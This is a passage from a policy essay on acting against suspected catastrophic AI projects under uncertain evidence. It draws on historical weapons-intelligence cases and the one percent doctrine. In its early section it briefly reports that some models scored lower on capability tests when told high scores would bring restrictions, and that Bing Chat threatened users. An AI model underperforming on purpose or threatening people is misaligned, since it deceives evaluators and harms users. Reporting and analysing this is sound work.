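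This moment is hard to identify when progress is fast, because outsiders' information quickly goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR, which makes these measurements, calculated in January 2026 that the doubling time since 2024 was only 89 days, and later readings put it at about four months. If the length doubles every four months, a six-month-old intelligence assessment understates it by a factor of nearly three.

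Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down by 2030, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They also report that some models scored lower on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions, so tests may miss the abilities that would show little time was left to act. CNAS adds that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, in which case officials could miss the last chance to act without noticing.

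Suppose officials think the last moment to act is equally likely to fall in any of the next 24 months. The chance of passing it in the first month is about 4%. After a year, if it hasn't yet passed, the chance of passing it in the next month is about 8%. The longer a government has waited safely, therefore, the more it should worry about the next month.

Some people expect a smaller disaster to prove the danger in time to act. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Some panellists thought such warnings would lead to protective rules before anything worse happened. But the events panellists most often expected were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, which would give little evidence about whether a superintelligent system would escape control.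 A smaller disaster could also come after the last moment to act.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may choose ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, and may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Developers contribute to the delay by keeping much of what they know about their systems private. Major laws also take years, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month.

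Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue against demanding conclusive evidence before acting. They think the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and that companies are willing to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on why. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, some engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Nine safe flights would happen 91% of the time if the engineers were right and almost always if the managers were, so the record gave very little reason to believe the managers.

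Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They note that five of the seventeen people who wrote a recent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to AI companies. These ties are a reason to check the article's claims carefully, but they don't make the claims wrong.

In the article, Rishi Bommasani and others ask for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their book *AI Snake Oil*, arguing that estimates of AGI risk are meaningless without past data to calibrate them. They advise policymakers not to act on such estimates.

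Early measures can turn out to be needless. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Early measures can also go out of date. Some current rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, which such a threshold doesn't measure. A government that has built its rules around training compute may find them hard to change.

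The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most of the early measures that Casper and colleagues want would help governments gather evidence. Suppose a rule requiring developers to report dangerous test results costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe. Its threshold is 1%, compared with 14% for a strike that carries a 2% risk of war. An argument that justifies the reporting rule can therefore fall far short of justifying the strike.

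The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) suggests asking of any proposal whether the evidence that would settle it is likely to arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in, and whether anyone could produce it sooner. A government can wait for evidence that will come in time. Otherwise, it has to decide on what it already knows or find a way to extend the time it has to act. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that leaders should plan for AI crises now because nobody can know how the technology will develop. A government with plans ready needs less time to prepare, so it can wait longer for evidence before choosing.

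## Past decisions about suspected weapons programmes

Governments have often had to decide whether to act against a suspected weapons programme before they could prove what it was. In some cases investigators later established much of the truth, so we can check whether the government raised a false alarm, missed a threat or judged correctly.

### The Al-Shifa factory, 1998

On 7 August 1998, bombs at the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam killed 224 people. The US government blamed al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's network. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. US officials believed the factory was making an ingredient of nerve gas and had links to bin Laden. They presented the strike both as retaliation and as a way to prevent a chemical attack.

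The chemical evidence was a single soil sample containing EMPTA, a compound that forms near the end of the process for making the nerve agent VX. According to The New York Review of Books, the CIA concluded that only VX production could explain the amount in the sample, and ruled out an accident. CBS News reported days after the strike that officials had no doubt. But at the final meeting before the strike, the CIA's director, George Tenet, told President Clinton that the agency was still working to "close the intelligence gaps on this target", according to notes that *The New York Times* later obtained and The Christian Science Monitor's *Sudanese factory destroyed by US now a shrine* describes.

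The CIA had considered other reasons for EMPTA to be in the soil, but a sample can also mislead because someone collected it in the wrong place, mislabelled it or misread the test. Rouhi (1999) reported in *Analytical credibility* that officials released almost no details of how they had handled the sample. Suppose, for illustration, that one suspect factory in 100 makes nerve gas ingredients, and that 90% of those would yield a sample that tests positive for EMPTA. Such a sample would raise the probability that a factory makes the ingredients to 90% if one harmless factory in 1,000 would yield one by mistake, but only to 15% if one in 20 would.

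Evidence soon emerged that the factory had made medicines. In February 1999, *The New York Times* reported that experts had found no arms chemicals there. That does not prove the original sample wrong, because the sample was taken months before the strike. Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send a fact-finding mission, and Human Rights Watch (1998) urged Washington to support a search of the factory, but the council never sent a mission. The strike's defenders stood by it. Replying to a critic in *The New York Review of Books* (2002), they accused him of caring more about European opinion than about preventing a possible attack on Americans.

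The strike killed one person directly. Werner Daum, then Germany's ambassador to Sudan, later guessed that several tens of thousands of people had died because they could not get the factory's medicines. Nobody has counted such deaths, and his figure may be far too high. The US government never conceded that it had hit the wrong target, but the evidence fits a false alarm much better than a justified strike.

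### Osirak and the secret programme that followed

In 1981 Iraq was about to finish Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold it. Israel's government believed that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq had plenty of oil and little need for nuclear power, and it had bought equipment that could help separate plutonium from used fuel. But it had also signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bans most countries from building nuclear weapons. French technicians worked at the site, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were to check the fuel.

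Israel also had a deadline, because bombing the reactor once it was running could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqis and a French engineer. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

Supporters of the raid think it kept Saddam from having a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, thanked the former commander of Israel's air force for making the Gulf War easier. Critics think the raid made matters worse. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited the ruins, argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. In 2011 the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued from Iraqi sources that, before the raid, Saddam had been drifting towards a weapons option without firmly committing to it. After the raid he started a secret programme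 to enrich uranium, with far more money and staff than before.

If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid destroyed its target but raised the chance of an Iraqi bomb, so its e was negative. No probability of danger can justify an action with a negative e. But nobody can observe what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. It might have given him trained staff and a cover for secret work even if it never produced plutonium for a bomb.

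Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme before the Gulf War, and American analysts badly underestimated it. In November 1990, having detected no formal, coordinated weapons effort, they judged that Iraq would probably not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the war they learned that Iraq had been trying a wide range of enrichment methods and had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. This account comes from the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb. The commission found that the surprise influenced American assessments of Iraq from the early 1990s onwards.

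### The invasion of Iraq, 2003

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies summed up their views on Iraq in a National Intelligence Estimate. The table compares their main claims with the findings of investigators, including the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion.

| Claim in the estimate | Main evidence | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade | Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes | No attempt to rebuild after 1991; the tubes were most likely for 81-millimetre rockets |
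| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to make them | An informant code-named Curveball | No stockpiles or mobile laboratories; Curveball had made up his story |
| Iraq probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, much of it made in the past year | Gaps in Iraq's accounts, its factories' capacity and satellite images of trucks at ammunition depots | No substantial stockpiles; the trucks had nothing to do with chemical weapons |

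The agencies were right about one thing, that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed.

The aluminium tubes show how the analysts went wrong. Iraq said they were for rockets, and they had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Most agencies called this explanation a cover story. Army rocket specialists supported that view because they judged the tubes too precisely made for rockets, but they didn't know how precisely Iraq's own rockets, or comparable American ones, had to be made. Experts at the State and Energy Departments disagreed and were closer to the truth.

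According to the commission, analysts took both confirming and contradictory facts as support for their theory, so almost nothing could disprove it. Under Bayes' rule, if a fact raises the probability that Iraq is hiding a bomb programme, its absence must lower that probability at least a little, so an analyst cannot consistently raise the estimate in both cases.

Three inquiries gave similar explanations for the failure but disagreed about how much to blame politicians. In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the evidence did not support most of the estimate's key judgements and blamed "groupthink", according to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005). The committee also found that American spies' instructions were based on the assumption that Iraq had banned weapons, and did not include finding out whether it did. The United States had no human sources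 of its own on those weapons in Iraq after 1998.

A few days later, a British committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found that the government's public dossier had stretched the evidence to its limits. Ministers had wanted a document that would make the case for action. *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, part of Sir John Chilcot's later inquiry into the war, quotes the committee's much kinder view of earlier British work on Iraq's nuclear programme. The committee praised the analysts for drawing on many sources, considering rival explanations and correcting earlier mistakes. It found the analysts more inclined to assume the worst about chemical and biological weapons.

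Silberman and Robb's commission called the American assessments "dead wrong" but found no sign that political pressure had produced them. The Arms Control Association noted that the commission did not examine how politicians had used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the jump in alarm between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggests, but does not prove, undue influence.

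An internal CIA review defended the estimate as reasonable given what analysts knew. Even inside Iraq, only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy his stocks. The commission agreed that the initial suspicion was reasonable, but faulted analysts for coming to presume it was true and for not telling officials how little evidence they had. An estimate of 40%, with a clear statement that the evidence was thin, might still have led to war, but Congress and America's allies would have known how weak the evidence was when they made their decisions.

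The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The search for weapons officially ended in January 2005. Some supporters had other reasons for the invasion, such as removing a dictator, but the public case for it rested on a false alarm about weapons.

### Asking Iraq to prove a negative

During the 1990s, the United States and the UN had to find evidence of banned weapons before they could justify further action against Iraq. Before the invasion, the American and British governments reversed this requirement. "The burden of proof lies with Saddam Hussein," said Ari Fleischer, the White House press secretary, in December 2002. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) compares the change to environmental rules that require a company to show that its product is safe.

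A company can run safety tests, but Iraq had no comparable way to prove that it had no weapons. Stern and Wiener note that if Saddam had handed over some material, officials would have suspected that he was hiding more, and if he had denied having any, they would have accused him of stonewalling. His denial had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because he would have denied having weapons whether or not he had them. The UN inspectors who returned in late 2002 could have provided better evidence. They found no banned stockpiles, but American agencies did not change their assessments. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, later complained that the Bush administration had treated "unaccounted for" as meaning "existing".

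The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stocks after the Gulf War to get sanctions lifted, but kept obstructing inspectors because he wanted to look strong at home and abroad. A government that is afraid of its neighbours may refuse to prove its innocence even when it could. The developers of a harmless AI project might also refuse if proof required showing their methods to competitors.

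Still, someone has to bear the burden of proof, and placing it on the owner can draw out information that only the owner has. This works only if a harmless owner can pass the test and a dangerous one usually can't. According to Outside the Beltway's *Feaver on WMD*, the political scientist Peter Feaver argued in 2004 that even another year of inspections in Iraq would have left governments guessing. Inspectors could never have ruled out every hidden stockpile, but they could have greatly lowered the estimated likelihood of one, and Washington decided before they had finished.

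### Syria's reactor, 2007

In 2007, Israel showed the United States photographs, taken inside a building in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates, of a nuclear reactor under construction. It closely resembled the one North Korea had used to make plutonium. American analysts had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium and no work on warheads.

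In 2007, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor in Syria. Bush declined and offered diplomacy backed by the threat of force instead. He later wrote in his memoirs that he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. Olmert didn't want to wait until the reactor held fuel, and on 6 September Israeli jets destroyed it.

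Israel said nothing about the raid for years, which let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, pretend that nothing important had happened. He didn't retaliate. Syria cleared the site, put up a new building and denied that there had ever been a reactor. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. Seven years after the raid, Islamic State, a jihadist army, captured much of the surrounding province.

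Few preventive strikes look better in hindsight than Israel's 2007 bombing of a Syrian reactor. Israel had photographs from inside the building, the reactor held no fuel, and Syria was too weak to retaliate and could deny that the building was a reactor. But nobody has shown what Assad meant to do with the plutonium it would have produced. US intelligence analysts had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, which separated two questions that people had confused over Iraq. Someone judging an AI project can likewise ask separately whether a building holds a large training cluster and whether its owner means to build a superintelligence.

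### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja compare their deterrence proposal to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, so the results of those efforts matter for AI. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. By June 2025 it held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA said it had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme at that point, but Iran's intentions were in dispute.

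Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. They destroyed or badly damaged all three of the active enrichment plants that inspectors knew of, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). But Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in March 2026 that a little over 200 kilograms of uranium had been in tunnels at Isfahan and was probably still there.

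Before the strikes, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily. Since then Iran has kept them out of the bombed enrichment plants, and Grossi reported in November 2026 that his agency could not rule out that nuclear material had been diverted (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). Inspectors have never visited one plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due there the next day, but the bombing stopped them (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, 2026). Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Whether or not that is fair, owners who think inspection reports will guide bombers have a reason to refuse inspections.

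The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop it from building a bomb. After three months of war, the IAEA's overall assessment had barely changed, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes*. Heavy fighting wound down in April, but JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes American air strikes and Iranian drone attacks in mid-November. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi has warned that the war may persuade some factions in Tehran that they need a bomb.

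It is too early to say whether the attacks on Iran were a mistake. They clearly reduced its ability to enrich uranium, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about where the uranium is, so any later decision to strike will rest on worse evidence. The Osirak case suggests the answer may take ten years to appear.

### Programmes that analysts underrated

Feaver listed eleven occasions when a weapons programme proved more advanced than American intelligence had thought, and Stern and Wiener repeat the list. The list covers the Soviet Union in 1949, China in 1964, India in 1974 and 1998, Iraq in 1991 and 1995, North Korea in 1994 and 2002, Pakistan in 1998, and Iran and Libya in 2003. On this evidence, analysts usually underestimate the danger.

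Feaver's list leaves out overestimates. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons, found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. The results differ partly because Feaver counted surprises. An unexpected test explosion makes headlines, so it is easier to remember than a predicted bomb that never arrives.

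Some of Feaver's own entries are also mixed. Silberman and Robb's commission praised American spies for discovering Libya's nuclear programme, according to Time's *No Holds Barred*. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German intelligence on India and Argentina, reports that in 1965 British analysts thought India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. In 1969 they expected India not to start a weapons programme within five years and promised ministers six months' warning of any test except a simple demonstration. The analysts gave no warning before India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, but in December 1973 they had written that India might develop nuclear explosives for supposedly peaceful purposes, which is how India described the test. The study found that agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected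 an arms race between the country they were assessing and a rival, and that more information about a government's intentions did not by itself make them more accurate.

Most of these surprises were not missed threats in the sense used here, because no catastrophe followed. The Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear bombs, and none of them has used one in war. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. If they had attacked, people might now credit the strike with saving the world from a Chinese bomb. The six decades since then without a nuclear war over China are some evidence, though not proof, that the restraint was safe.

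### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

In the cases so far, officials had months or years to decide, but operators of nuclear warning systems have had minutes, and three times they doubted an alarm that turned out to be false. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. Fighter planes took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the number of incoming missiles on American displays change at random. Bomber crews started their engines while officers noticed that the numbers made no sense and that the sensors had detected no missiles.

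In the best-known case, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was a malfunction. He reasoned that the Americans would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and radars on the ground had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had probably detected sunlight on high clouds, not missile flames.

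Petrov's first reason was an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all malfunctions would show so few. Seeing five missiles then has a likelihood ratio of 1/50, so it is strong evidence against an attack, even though the screen shows one under way. The analysts who studied Iraq's tubes could similarly have asked how often a real bomb programme would buy tubes that match a known rocket exactly.

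The American officers also had a second set of instruments that could fail in different ways, whereas much of the case on Iraq depended on one informant. But doubt would have been the wrong response to a real attack. People remember Petrov because he was right, and if an officer had ever believed a false alarm and launched, few people might have survived to study the mistake.

### How a miss leads to a false alarm

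In Iraq, a raid in 1981 was followed by a secret programme, a missed threat in 1991 and a false alarm in 2003. American agencies' failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 added to the fear of missing another threat. Butler's committee said it was well known that the memory of past failures can cause later overestimates. Feaver similarly commented that "intelligence failures beget intelligence failures".

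The Iraq analysts learned from 1991 that their detection rate was lower than they had thought, so finding nothing should have reassured them less. If an analyst is 70% sure that a country has a secret programme, and a search that wrongly flags 10% of harmless countries finds nothing, the estimate should fall to 21% if the search catches 90% of real programmes. If it catches only 40%, the estimate should still fall, but only to 61%. The lower detection rate also makes a positive finding weaker, cutting its likelihood ratio from 9 to 4. The analysts went too far by treating a lack of evidence as proof of concealment, and they ignored the effect on positive findings.

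A false alarm can make governments more reluctant to act against later suspected threats. In 2007, four years after the invasion of Iraq, Bush refused to bomb Syria without a firm finding that it had a weapons programme. British MPs cited Iraq when they voted against military action in Syria in 2013.

### What analysts gain and lose

Analysts also have personal reasons to exaggerate. The retired Israeli general Shlomo Brom traced Israel's mistakes about Iraq to the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Afterwards, officials found people to blame and punished them. Brom wrote that an analyst who gives a bleak forecast becomes a hero if it comes true, and if it doesn't, everyone is too relieved to complain. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA history of the agency's work on the Soviet Union, describes a similar habit in the Cold War. Analysts leaned towards the worst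 plausible case because an underestimate could mean defeat, while they thought an overestimate would only waste money on defence.

This reasoning would be sound if the analyst were making the decision. But the official applies the threshold p*, which already reflects that a missed threat is worse than a false alarm, so an analyst who raises the estimate for the same reason counts that fact twice. In the illustrative example, suppose the evidence supports a 4% chance of danger and a cautious analyst reports 12%. The official acts because 12% exceeds the 10% threshold. Acting has an expected loss of 70 units and waiting has one of 40, so the analyst's caution adds 30 units of expected loss.

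People who study AI projects have different incentives. A safety researcher may win attention for a frightening forecast, but a developer loses money if its own staff raise an alarm about its product. A government that relies on both may hear exaggerated warnings about rivals and understated ones about domestic companies.

### How caveats disappear

Doubts about the intelligence on Iraq often did not reach the people who needed them. In the October estimate, the admission that American agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War appeared on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The president's daily briefings were short, with headlines written to catch his attention, and repeated reports from the same source looked like independent confirmation. After October, some intelligence officers came to seriously doubt Curveball,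 but nobody told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, while he was trying to remove weak claims from his speech to the UN.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), officials' public statements also dropped the probabilities and expressions of uncertainty that analysts had included. In Britain, the claim that Iraq could use its weapons within 45 minutes referred to battlefield weapons, but that qualification was lost as officials edited the dossier. Butler's committee concluded that readers may have thought the intelligence "fuller and firmer" than it was.

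Analysts also failed to carry their doubts from one judgment to the next. One of them told the Silberman-Robb commission that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons. Curveball's invented stories about biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind was probably hiding the other. His stories therefore raised the estimates for both kinds. If a conclusion depends on three claims, each 70% likely when the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is only 34%. An analyst who treats the first two as settled will report 70%.

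Officials deciding about an AI project could ask for the estimate as a number, with its sources and the strongest dissent on the first page. Numbers can also be wrong, but an editor can't change 34% to 70% without noticing, as he might when rewording a verbal estimate.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

These cases are few, and most are famous because something went very badly or very well. The list would not include a government that investigated a suspicious factory, found that it made aspirin and took no action, or a successful sabotage operation that is still secret. The cases therefore can't show how often governments make either error, though they are better evidence of how the errors happen.

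Nuclear programmes also leave physical traces. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, and until the bombing began the IAEA could state Iran's stock to a tenth of a kilogram. Software can leave far fewer traces. Copying a model's weights removes nothing from the original site, so an inspector will find nothing missing. The large data centres used to train models are easier to find, but as Arnold's examples show, finding one isn't enough to know what its owners are doing inside.

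Experts agree on what a nuclear weapon is and roughly what it would do, so investigators who reached the ruins in Syria or the factories in Iraq knew what would count as proof. But experts still disagree about which AI capabilities would make a project catastrophic, so a government might examine every computer in a building and still not know whether its alarm had been false.

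## The one percent doctrine and how it misfires

Even a full search of a building may not prove what an AI project would have done, so officials may want a rule for responding without proof. Dick Cheney, then the US vice president, suggested one in November 2001. People call it the one percent doctrine, after journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book of that name.

### The briefing in November 2001

After the attacks of 11 September, the CIA learned that Osama bin Laden and his deputy had recently met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, in Afghanistan. According to Time's summary of the book, CIA director George Tenet was briefing Cheney about the meeting in the White House Situation Room when Cheney called the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event". In the passage that Digby's Blog reproduces, Cheney admits that he isn't sure how to deal with such an event, then says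 that if there is even a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda with a nuclear bomb, the government must treat the danger "as a certainty in terms of our response". He adds that the issue is not "finding a preponderance of evidence".

The quotation comes from Suskind's reporting, and former officials disputed other parts of his book. Cheney was talking about one particular threat, but Suskind summarized the rule much more broadly, saying officials were to act as if a 1% chance of "the unimaginable" were a certainty. In an interview with The American Prospect, he said the rule guided American policy for years. But Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration obviously did not treat every 1% threat as certain.

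The chance that Mahmood had helped al-Qaeda was much higher than 1%. *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins, 2002) describes him as the designer of a reactor that could make enough plutonium for two or three bombs a year. After he retired, he ran a charity in Afghanistan with the Taliban's approval. According to press reports, he and a colleague admitted discussing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons with al-Qaeda leaders in August 2001, and he failed half a dozen lie detector tests, which he blamed on poor health. A Pakistani official put the chance that the two men had given the Taliban nuclear arms at "less than zero", but Albright and Higgins thought the two had probably given some nuclear help.

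The one percent in Cheney's sentence is the chance that scientists were helping al-Qaeda, but the catastrophe depends on al-Qaeda getting a bomb. The two scientists reportedly told bin Laden that he couldn't make a nuclear weapon from the radioactive material he claimed to have. Officials could therefore have thought it 70% likely that Mahmood had given advice and far less than 1% likely that al-Qaeda would have a bomb within a year.

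### A small chance and a full response

Cheney was right that a 1% chance of a vast loss can justify a serious response. By the break-even formula, it does so when the net cost of a missed threat is at least 99 times the cost of a false alarm. In the illustrative example the ratio is only nine, so a 1% suspicion doesn't justify acting. If the catastrophe cost 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the ratio would be 99 and a 1% suspicion would be just enough. Stern and Wiener make a similar calculation with lives. A 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 500,000 people means an expected 5,000 deaths a year, and they would give the risk extra weight because people mind one huge disaster more than the same number of scattered deaths.

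He was also right to reject preponderance of the evidence as the standard, which in an American civil court means that a claim is more likely true than not. The threshold in the example is 10%, so a government that waited until it was more than 50% sure would often act too late.

His mistake was to call for the same response to a 1% chance as to a certainty. If a project is certain to be dangerous, acting against it prevents an expected 500 units of loss, so a government could reasonably accept up to 500 units of loss from acting. If the project is 1% likely to be dangerous, acting prevents an expected 5 units, and the government should accept no more than 5. An official who treats the 1% as a certainty will set this limit a hundred times too high.

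The waste is easier to see with many suspicions. Suppose a government has a hundred independent suspicions, each with a 1% chance of being right, and spends 5,000 units taking full action on every one. On average one of the hundred projects is dangerous, and acting works half the time, so the government prevents an expected 500 units of loss. Its total expected loss is 5,500, compared with 1,000 if it had done nothing.

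If each action also has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war, acting against all hundred projects cuts the chance of at least one AI catastrophe from 63% to 39% but creates an 87% chance of at least one war.

### Threats without a ranking

An official who treats every threat with a probability of 1% or more as certain cannot use probability to decide which to deal with first. Suppose a government can carry out only one operation, and believes one project has a 60% chance of causing a loss of 500 units and another has a 1% chance of causing the same loss. Stopping the first removes 300 units of expected loss and stopping the second removes 5, but the doctrine treats both losses as certain.

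In a 2008 London Review of Books article on Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron cites an example from Suskind's book. American officials suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of its targets in digital pictures. Because of such suspicions, soldiers flooded Grand Central Station in New York at various times in 2003. The theory turned out to be almost entirely unfounded.

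No government can act on every 1% threat, so officials who claim to follow the doctrine will choose among threats for some other reason. Washington Monthly argues that nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening, so the rule lets them act whenever they like and ignore analysis they don't want to hear. *Applying the "One Percent Doctrine" in a Vacuum* (Anonymous Liberal, 2006), a guest post on a lawyer's blog, observed that the administration had done almost nothing to increase security at American ports in more than four years, although a terrorist's nuclear bomb would most likely arrive through one. *The one per cent doctrine* (Bertram, 2008) notes that the government didn't apply the rule to climate change either, though even a determined sceptic must put the chance of man-made warming above 1%.

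Governments could have a very large number of 1% suspicions about AI projects. Suppose the world has 800 big data centres, which is near the middle of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and that one of them hosts a dangerous project. An alarm from the inspectors in the example raises the chance that a site is dangerous from about 0.1% to 1.1%. A government that followed the doctrine would then attack all of the roughly 81 sites the inspectors flagged, and about 80 of them would be harmless.

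### The cost and success of the response

Treating a danger as certain means replacing p with 1 in the formula, so acting seems worthwhile whenever C is less than eL. In the example, an official would then approve any action with more than a 5% chance of success. If the real probability of the danger is 1%, the action isn't worthwhile even if it always succeeds, because it removes at most 10 units of expected loss and costs 50.

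Paulos (2006), in *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine*, makes the same point with everyday cases. A doctor sees a woman who has had a sore throat and fatigue for months, puts the chance of cancer at 1% or more, and orders chemotherapy. A gambler notices that two dice come up 12 almost 3% of the time and bets his house on 12. The bet could be good if the casino paid more than 35 to 1, but he doesn't ask about the payout.

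One of Waldron's examples is torture. Many people who oppose torture make an exception for a prisoner who certainly knows where a nuclear bomb is about to go off. Anyone who accepts that exception and also follows the doctrine must allow torture when there is a 1% chance that the bomb exists and the prisoner knows where it is. Over many such cases, interrogators would torture about 99 people who knew nothing for each one who knew where a bomb was.

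Sunstein objects that the doctrine leaves out the costs of the response, including the new hazards it creates. Waldron agrees, but criticises Sunstein for paying too little attention to who bears those costs. This matters for AI because a government that bombs a foreign data centre reduces a risk to its own citizens but kills citizens of another country. If it counted only its own losses in C, the cost of acting, it would set its threshold for acting too low.

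### Less reason to gather evidence

Suskind objects that the doctrine separates analysis from action. Evidence is useful to a decision-maker only if it could change the decision, and under the doctrine it can do so only by moving the estimate across the 1% line. In the example, a clean inspection divides the odds of danger by nine. If officials start with an estimate above about 8%, a clean inspection still leaves it above 1%, so they will attack regardless of the result and have no reason to send inspectors.

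An official who uses the 10% threshold has good reason to send inspectors. If the starting estimate is 10%, acting and waiting both have an expected loss of 100 units. Sending inspectors first, and acting only if they raise an alarm, lowers the expected loss to 64 units.

The project's owner might accept inspections that expose trade secrets in order to avoid an attack. If a clean report can't prevent the attack, the owner has no reason to let inspectors in.

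### Stern and Wiener on precaution in security

Stern and Wiener see Cheney's kind of reasoning as part of a wider pattern. In September 2002 the Bush administration published a National Security Strategy that promised "anticipatory action" against enemies even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Stern and Wiener argue that this was the precautionary principle, which environmentalists use to justify regulating a product before anyone has proved it harmful. President Bush warned that waiting for threats to materialise fully would mean waiting too long. Also in 2002, the European Union's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said that people who smell smoke don't wait until the house is burning down.

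The American right favoured precaution against terrorists but distrusted it for food and climate, while the left tended to do the opposite. Stern and Wiener think both sides should judge each precaution by its consequences instead of its label. They would weigh the reduction in danger and any side benefits against the costs and the new risks that the action creates.

Stern and Wiener argue that a real threat is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify action. An uncertain danger can justify a response if the expected benefit is large enough, and a certain one may not if the response is costly, dangerous or unlikely to work.

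Their most serious example of a risk created by the response is the chance that invading Iraq would scatter its weapons. No stockpiles turned up, but thieves took 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had sealed. The risk of scattering would have been greater if Iraq had really had the weapons, so the same fact that would have justified the invasion would also have made it more dangerous. An attack on an AI project could have the same flaw. If the project really has a dangerous model, its engineers can copy the files to other sites when they see an attack coming. If the target is only a cloud service, an attack scatters nothing dangerous.

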